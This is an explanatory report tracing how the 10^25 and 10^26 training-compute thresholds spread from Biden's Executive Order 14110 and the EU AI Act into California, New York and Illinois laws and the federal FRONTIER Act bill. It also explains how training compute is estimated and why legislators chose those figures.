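# The spread of the 10^25 and 10^26 training-compute thresholds through frontier AI laws and codes

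## What is a training-compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is a number in a law that determines which AI models the law covers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting dangerous incidents. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set it at 10^26, and California, New York and Illinois have since written that figure into their statutes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached Congress in July 2026, uses the same figure.

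Every frontier AI law needs a scoping test, the rule that determines which models or companies it covers. A compute threshold is a scoping test for the model. Most of the American laws combine it with a developer test, based on the company's revenue or its spending on AI. A company can meet one of these tests without meeting the other.

### Counting the operations

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s stands for operations per second and measures how fast a chip or cluster works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. By that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Even specialists mix the two up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international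 rules by the think tank CSIS, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second when discussing thresholds that are all totals.

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set one threshold for models, at 10^26 operations, and another for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a training run of that size would take longer.

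Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. For language models of the usual design, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets (the statutes call them model weights). D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

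Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26. With the same parameter count, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

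The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Some newer models use only part of their parameters on each token, and for those, N must count only the parameters in use. Developers also use compute in later stages, such as fine-tuning on specialized data and reinforcement learning, and the laws differ somewhat in how much of this they count toward the total.

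### Why lawmakers chose compute

Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that developers can work out before training whether the law will apply, since they choose the size of the model and of its training data in advance. Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and their results depend on who designs them.

Outsiders can also check a compute figure, at least roughly, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Biden's order made use of this. It required reports from developers, and it also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

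Training a leading model takes specialized hardware and many millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities, individual researchers and most small companies without an explicit exemption.

Training compute is linked to capability, but only loosely. Researchers have found that a model's error rate falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data increase together, a pattern described by scaling laws. Performance on particular tasks improves less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic. Scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Such jumps, which some researchers attribute to all-or-nothing scoring, make it hard to infer a particular ability from a compute total, and harder still to infer a particular danger. The paper therefore recommends treating a threshold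 as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and pairing it with a way to update the number. How well compute still works even as a filter is now disputed.

California's legislature wrote several of the practical reasons for using compute into law. Its 2025 statute, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. According to the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must weigh three criteria: developers should be able to tell early, if possible before training, whether the law will cover them; the determination should be simple; and people outside the company should be able to verify it. A more accurate measure of danger could do badly on all three criteria, which partly explains why legislators have stayed with compute.

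### The laws compared

The EU AI Act has a special category for the most capable models, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds unless the company shows that it is wrong. The European Commission can also decide to put a model below the threshold into the category. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of an EU law without a full new legislative procedure.

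The American state laws define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model's capabilities and risks don't affect whether it meets this definition, so even a highly capable one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is excluded. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

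SB 53's revenue test sorts developers into two tiers of duty. Developers that meet only the compute test must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. Both duties would apply even to a start-up with no revenue if it trained a large enough model. Only large frontier developers, those that also have revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. CSIS's description of SB 53 as covering only companies above $500 million omits the smaller developers.

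California had tried a stricter approach a year earlier with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the training run cost more than $100 million at market rates for cloud computing. The company's size was not part of the test.

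New York adopted California's definitions through a chapter amendment, a statute that revises a bill under a deal struck when the governor signs it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers would change it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It repealed the earlier text and put a new article in its place (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum found the two states' definitions identical, except that New York exempts university research and requires some connection with the state.

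Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It was the third such state law and, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the first to require a yearly independent audit. Two law firms' summaries of the signed act confirm that the scope matches. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the 10^26 definition, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the $500 million revenue test. The 2028 start date in the table comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, meaning the version that one chamber had passed.

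The FRONTIER Act keeps the compute threshold but changes the developer test. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large frontier developer is one that, over the preceding 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could meet that test but not California's. The bill would also preempt state law by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced.

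| Law | Date | Status | Compute number | Developer test | Main duty triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | October 30, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training activities, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | Adopted June 13, 2024 | In force | Over 10^25 (presumption) | None | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
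| SB 1047 (California) | Introduced February 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10^26; from 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | None; training had to cost over $100 million, or fine-tuning over $10 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Over 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework |
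| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6, 2026 | Enacted; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; yearly outside audit |
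| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Referred to House committees | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion ("large"), or over $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large") | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; yearly outside audit; for "very large" developers, assessment by a licensed outside body |

### Two numbers, a factor of ten apart

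The table contains two compute thresholds, and the American one, 10^26, is ten times the European one, 10^25. CSIS, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, so about six times as many models were above the European threshold. Both counts are probably too low, since developers no longer publish training figures for many of their leading models.

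*The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, compute grows tenfold, the difference between 10^25 and 10^26, in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

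Biden's order used the 10^26 threshold only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which the department was then to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but all three state laws that use the number came later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model, in which Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California and New York.

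When states copy the same threshold, a developer can make one calculation and know where it stands in three states. Copying may also make the threshold hard to change. Each new law that adopts the number gives the next legislature another reason to keep it, because a different test would give developers a second threshold to track. SB 53 also directs the Department of Technology to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards when it recommends changes. The result could be lock-in, where a rule stays in place because others have adopted it, even if a different one would now work better. But the legislatures may equally have kept 10^26 because it suited them, and may drop it once it no longer does.

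## Where did 10^25 and 10^26 come from?

The first legal text to use 10^26 was Executive Order 14110, which adopted it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. Section 4.2, as the Federal Register prints it, contains three such interim figures for what companies had to report:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, more than 10^23 operations
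- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, provided that the machines stood in a single data center and that a network faster than 100 gigabits per second linked them

Section 4.2 gives no reasons for any of the three figures. The cluster figure is the easiest to explain. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many leading developers were using by 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second in training, so reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 of them. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked*, an article about a later federal rule, put the clusters used for the leading models at the time at the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, and those for the next generation at around 100,000. The order's cluster threshold therefore roughly matched the size of the clusters that developers would build for their next models.

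The biological threshold, 10^23, is a thousand times lower than the general one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that specialized biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold of 10^26 would miss them. They were unsure that a compute threshold suits biology, because data quality matters more there, researchers know less about how performance scales, and many organizations can afford training runs of that size. An outside estimate put one biological model above 10^23 by July 2024. A threshold of 10^23 for every kind of model would have covered far more developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* counts over 200 models above that level, up from two in 2017.

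The order also used 10^26 in a provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. This provision rested on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, while the reporting duties for developers rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. The cloud provision covered a training run only if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the kind described above, so a foreign customer who spread the work over several smaller data centers would have escaped it. Since the drafters applied the same number to two different dangers, they probably chose it for the models it would cover rather than deriving it from an analysis of either danger.

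### An example in an appendix

The figure 10^26 had already appeared in July 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from think tanks, universities and AI companies. The paper argues for safety standards, and possibly licenses, for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. An appendix on how a law might define such models mentions the figure twice.

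The paper first says that a regulator could assume that any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, might have dangerous capabilities. A page later, it suggests a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP", so that small and academic developers would know the law did not apply to them. The paper makes no definite recommendation and says that none of the approaches it describes seems fully satisfying.

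A safe exemption requires a threshold low enough that no dangerous model falls below it, while a fair presumption of danger requires one high enough that most models above it deserve the scrutiny. A single number can meet both requirements if dangerous capabilities begin at roughly that amount of compute, but the appendix contains no calculation showing that they begin at 10^26.

Two remarks in the appendix help explain the choice. The first is that no broadly capable model had yet shown sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so a threshold above the compute of every existing model would not exempt any model already considered dangerous enough. The second is a footnote's estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone, so any developer above the threshold could afford to comply. That estimate may have been low. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,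 said that GPT-4 had cost "much more" than $100 million, though his figure could include costs other than the final training run, and outside estimates put that model's training compute at about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP.

The appendix also addressed two weaknesses of a fixed threshold. First, better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so the appendix suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Second, someone could take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further, so the appendix suggested some minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a hundredth to a tenth of the threshold compute. Biden's order had no formula for lowering its threshold and left all updates to the Commerce Department.

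Other proposed thresholds spanned about a factor of a hundred. The main text of *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions an alternative that some of its authors preferred, which was to regulate development at the frontier itself, for instance any model trained with more compute than those already deployed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites proposals that set such a threshold at 10^26 and others that set it at 10^27. Still other proposals would have set the threshold at the level of existing models, around 10^25.

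Some early advice to Washington asked for thresholds in general terms. In comments dated July 20, 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) urged the federal government to set "appropriate thresholds" for frontier models and to have data centers check the identity of customers who used large amounts of compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, reviewed early proposals from researchers, companies and lawmakers and found none "shovel-ready".

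### What officials said about 10^26

The best evidence for the drafters' reasons comes from unnamed officials speaking to reporters and experts around the time of the signing. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who attended a White House briefing before the order came out, recalled an official explaining that the administration had set the threshold so that it would miss current models but probably capture the next generation (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*). CIO Dive, a trade publication, quoted a senior administration official saying the same. That official began with "My understanding is", which sounds like someone passing on a decision they hadn't made.

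Estimates of GPT-4's training compute fit this account. OpenAI has never published the figure. Henshall reported that Epoch AI's estimate was one-fifth of the 10^26 threshold, or about 2 × 10^25. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, written the day after the signing, gave the same number but described it as a rumor, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists 2.2 × 10^25. Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that rate, developers would go from GPT-4's level to 10^26 in a little over a year.

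The next generation arrived more slowly than that. Heim and Koessler found no model that a developer had officially reported above 10^26 by July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release. So for much of the time the order was in force, the general threshold covered planned training runs more than finished models. It still had some effect, because the order applied to companies that only intended to build such a model.

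Both Understanding AI and *Data-Centric AI Governance* call 10^26 "arbitrary". That is fair for the exact value, since nothing in the officials' explanation favors 10^26 over, say, 5 × 10^25, but less so for the general level, which followed from a decision to regulate the next generation of models but not the current one. Scharre called compute a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities and said that experts did not yet know how to define which models were dangerous enough to cover.

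Officials have spoken more freely about why they chose compute at all. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said that research on scaling laws and GPT-3, both from 2020, had convinced him before he joined the government in 2021 that computing power would decide who led in AI. He and a few colleagues first acted on the idea through export controls on chips. Buchanan conceded that the team had got some of the technical details of those controls wrong. In 2023 it switched to a different measure of chip performance, which he said it should have used in 2022. That experience may help to explain why the order directs the Commerce Department to keep its conditions up to date.

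It is unclear who proposed the number inside the government. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, helped write the order, which introduced broad reporting requirements for AI developers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Senator Ted Cruz later asked RAND's president for a detailed account of its role, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Even if RAND did shape the reporting requirements, it may not have picked 10^26. There is also no direct proof that the drafters took the figure from *Frontier AI Regulation*, but they probably at least knew the paper, given the timing, the identical number and the shared aim of exempting existing models.

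### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The European figure came out of trilogues, the closed meetings in which representatives of the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the European Commission settle the final text of most EU laws. In the autumn of 2023, one of the most contested and heavily lobbied questions was whether the AI Act should regulate the developers of foundation models at all, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. France and Germany opposed such rules in the Council, arguing that they would put French and German developers at a disadvantage, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*. The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for a top tier.

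Accounts of how the number for that top tier developed do not fully agree. Morrison Foerster reports that drafts from before the deal already suggested 10^25. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI industry's association, complained in its statement on the deal that negotiators had "tightened" the compute threshold in the latest trilogue. If the association meant the number itself, an earlier draft must have set it higher, and the American 10^26 would be an obvious candidate. But the association did not name an earlier figure, and it may have meant that the test had become stricter in some other way. At the time, a law firm writing on LexBlog could only infer from earlier proposals that models above "a certain number" of operations might fall into the top tier. There is no detailed public record of which institution first proposed 10^25 or what the others offered in reply.

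According to a news report, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission later said that the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models. It also said that the negotiators had not discussed whether particular models, such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, would qualify. It is hard to see how anyone could aim at the current generation without some idea of how much compute those models had used, so perhaps technical staff had made the comparison before the politicians met.

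Fortune (2023) reported on December 9 that, according to experts, GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically meet the 10^25 threshold. On the same day the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023), using a study by the think tank The Future Society, listed GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. Hacker approved of the duties but thought 10^25 was too high a threshold for them. The German association objected to using compute as a criterion at all, because developers were moving toward smaller models that needed less hardware.

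According to estimates collected in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the top tier empty when the negotiators agreed on it. A threshold of 10^24 would have added Anthropic's Claude 2, at 3.9 × 10^24, and Qwen-72B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.3 × 10^24. The models that commentators named as likely to exceed 10^25 came from American companies. That may have made the number easier for Paris and Berlin to accept, although none of these accounts gives it as the reason.

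Heim and Koessler explain the gap between the two numbers by sorting models into those above the current frontier (10^26 to 10^27 operations in 2024), those at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26) and those below it. Biden's order targeted the first group, where capabilities are hardest to predict. The EU also included the second, on the view that existing models might already show warning signs. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the two thresholds were the nearest powers of ten below and above it.

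The EU set the lower threshold but imposed the heavier duties. It required developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, while the United States asked only for information. This makes the difference between the thresholds more surprising, because a government might be expected to ask for reports from many developers and reserve expensive obligations for a few. Part of the explanation may be that a European developer could contest its classification, whereas the US threshold was a plain cut-off.

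### Other federal numbers

Even in the US federal government, 10^26 was one of several figures. Between 2024 and early 2025, federal agencies proposed or issued four AI rules that used compute in some form.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal on cloud customers, January 2024 | Left open | Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| Commerce proposal on reporting, September 2024 | 10^26 for models; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Developers and cluster owners report to the government |
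| Treasury rule on outbound investment, in effect from January 2, 2025 | 10^25, or 10^24 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | Ban on American investment in Chinese companies developing such models |
| | 10^23 | American investors must notify the Treasury |
| Commerce rule on AI diffusion, January 2025 | 10^26 for the weights of unpublished models; separate limits on chips | Exporters need a license |

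The cloud proposal shows that officials did not consider 10^26 settled. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, it said only that the criteria "may include" pre-training compute above "a specified quantity". The Commerce Department could have replaced the order's interim figures in its September 2024 reporting proposal, but it kept 10^26 for models and raised the network speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

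The Treasury wanted to keep American money out of Chinese AI development with military or intelligence uses. A threshold of 10^26 would have done little to achieve that, since it would have allowed investment in a company building a Chinese equivalent of GPT-4. The Treasury therefore set the threshold for its investment ban at 10^25, the same figure as the EU's, and required notice of investments from 10^23.

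The AI diffusion rule, announced a week before Biden left office, required licenses for exporting advanced chips and the most advanced models, as Mintz (2025) summarized it. In the leaked draft that Transformer described, countries in a middle tier could build a cluster of up to 32,000 H100s in 2025, and the limits implied that the largest clusters would roughly triple in size each year until 2027. Officials in the same department thus allowed for growth in their chip limits but kept the 10^26 figure for models fixed. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

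President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and a further order required agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Commerce Department had never finalized its reporting rule, so the interim 10^26 threshold was the only general threshold for models that the order ever had. No state had yet enacted 10^26 either. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and did not sign SB 53 until September 2025. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) nevertheless described 10^26 as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny".

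## How did 10^26 get into state laws and federal bills?

Biden's order applied to models whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Most later American texts repeat both the number and the wording. Floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part, while integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, which some chips perform more efficiently. Naming both presumably stops developers from avoiding the threshold by switching between them. The EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so the words "integer or" in a later text suggest that its drafter worked from Biden's order or something based on it.

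Shared wording is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't explain why anyone copied. For some of the laws, though, sponsors or committee staff wrote down where the number came from and why they wanted it.

### SB 1047 and Biden's order

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, less than four months after Biden signed the order. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, describes the order's reporting requirements and states that the bill "uses the same threshold". This is the clearest record of where any state bill got its threshold.

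Wiener's drafters also copied the order's definition of a computing cluster, including its figures for computing and network speed, according to AGORA's copy of the bill. They dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so the definition also applied when customers spread their work over several sites. They left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted the 10^26 threshold without the lower one.

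Wiener justified the 10^26 threshold to the committee by explaining that the largest existing models had probably used only about 10^25 operations, so a model that reached it would be larger than any yet trained. He said safety testing suggested that current models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs of them, and that nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing. White House officials had defended the number in much the same way. The committee's staff listed GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of the frontier models the bill focused on, although by Wiener's figures all three fell well short of the threshold.

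A press release for SB 1047 on the California Senate website cited Congress's paralysis and the uncertain future of Biden's order as reasons to act at state level. President Trump later revoked the order, but SB 1047 had already failed.

Besides the 10^26 threshold itself, the version before the committee in April covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This alternative would have kept equally capable models within the law as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train them. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It also predicted that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and argued that equating size with risk made the definition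 both too broad and too narrow. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff shared the worry about clarity and asked who would determine which benchmarks were commonly used. Wiener promised to make the definition clearer.

By June a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million, had replaced the bill's benchmark alternative. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that Wiener had announced the condition at a town hall meeting, saying "we're not looking to cover startups". The complaint about clarity probably led to the removal of the only part of the bill's definition that would have adjusted to better algorithms.

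In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis for the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, staff considered whether the 10^26 threshold might prove too high or too low. With better data and model designs, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause critical harm, and staff noted that the EU had already set its threshold there. Alternatively, models at 10^26 might prove harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when others existed at 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29. The committee responded by letting a new state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

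The same staff were more troubled by SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, which California had not taken from Biden's order. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. Below that amount, the original developer would have stayed responsible. But fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with very little compute. Staff cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 training examples begin to have an effect, which they converted to roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications, or about 65 million times as many. The original developer would thus have been responsible for changes made with up to nearly a third of the 10^26 operations that made a model covered, and staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over such a range. SB 53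 later dropped the separate fine-tuning threshold and kept 10^26.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that the key question in the debate was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system, so it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

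No other compute number would have satisfied both complaints. A lower threshold would have covered more of the small, specialized models but also extended the strict standards to many more harmless uses. Biden's order had already addressed part of the first complaint by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for specialized biological models, but California's drafters left that out.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted while Congress failed to act. But he wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

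### What the working group advised

The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments, and issued its final report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) divides thresholds into four kinds by what they measure and gives a precedent for each from another field of law.

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent | The group's view |
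|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Workplace-safety rules that partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs | Generally undesirable |
| Cost-level | Training compute or its price | Clean Air Act permits for facilities that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Compute should not stand alone |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Promising, but it is unclear which evaluations to trust |
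| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | EU rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may not know the figures, especially for open models |

The group started from the principle that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect startups might use headcount or revenue, and one worried about misuse might use the results of tests for the relevant capability. On this view, training compute is a stand-in for whatever concern led the legislature to regulate AI.

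Practical considerations could still justify using a proxy, and the group named the three that SB 53 later adopted as criteria for updates: early determination, simplicity and outside verification. On verification, the group cited an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance". Compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders can verify it only if they can monitor the machines that developers use.

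The group objected that different types of model need different amounts of compute, that algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient, and that compute does not measure how widely people use a model. Developers were also shifting compute from training models to running them. The group concluded that compute thresholds, "if used at all", might work best as an easy first filter for developers who may deserve closer scrutiny.

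The group did not recommend 10^26 or any other number. It held up the EU AI Act as an example because European regulators can also consider a model's benchmark results, number of users and other measures, and a scientific panel can alert them to models that the compute threshold misses. It advised lawmakers to provide ways to change both what is measured and the threshold value.

### How SB 53 kept the number

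Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described it in April. The July 8 version, three weeks after the working group's final report, also required safety protocols and incident reports from anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

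In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), committee staff again recorded the threshold's source, writing that it was ten times the EU's and "matches one of the thresholds used in SB 1047". They did not explain why Wiener had preferred the American figure. They also described the covered developers as those with access to 10^26 operations per second. This is a speed rather than a total, and reaching it would require about 100 billion H100 chips. The bill itself used the correct unit. The error suggests that staff were repeating a familiar figure without working out what it meant.

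The July version justified the threshold in a legislative finding, a statement of the facts behind a law. According to the finding, 10^26 "captures the current frontier of foundation model development" and covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Wiener had defended the same number in 2024 because it lay above every existing model. Developers had scaled up in the meantime, so each claim may have been accurate when it was made, but a threshold above the frontier is a different policy from one at the frontier. The committee's amendments then removed the finding, and AGORA's September text has no replacement, so the enacted law, like Biden's order, contains no reason for the number.

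The committee's staff responded to the working group's warning against using compute alone by quoting the group's passage about an initial filter and proposing a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. This was an odd way to follow the advice, since the group had cautioned against generic tests of company size in the same chapter. The revenue test only removed smaller companies from the list, whereas a filter in the group's sense would have led to a closer look at each model's risks.

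Later amendments made the compute threshold determine which models the bill covered, as well as which companies. In the July version, a single model above 10^26 made a company a "large developer", whose duties could extend to its other foundation models, including smaller ones. By September the bill excluded models below the threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue test to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, but the committee listed no change to the 10^26 figure.

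### Why Newsom signed it

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His signing statement, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented the law as a blueprint for AI policy "beyond our borders", especially while there was no comprehensive federal framework. His reasons for accepting a compute threshold he had criticized a year earlier can only be inferred.

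SB 53 imposed much lighter duties than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to have safeguards in place before training, and to hire outside auditors every year. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. An imprecise threshold does less damage when crossing it mainly triggers disclosure, so the lighter duties largely address Newsom's complaint about strict standards for basic functions.

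The revenue test probably helped the bill politically by reassuring smaller companies. It did not address the dangerous small models raised in Newsom's veto message, and if anything moved the law further from covering them. In another finding in the September text, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

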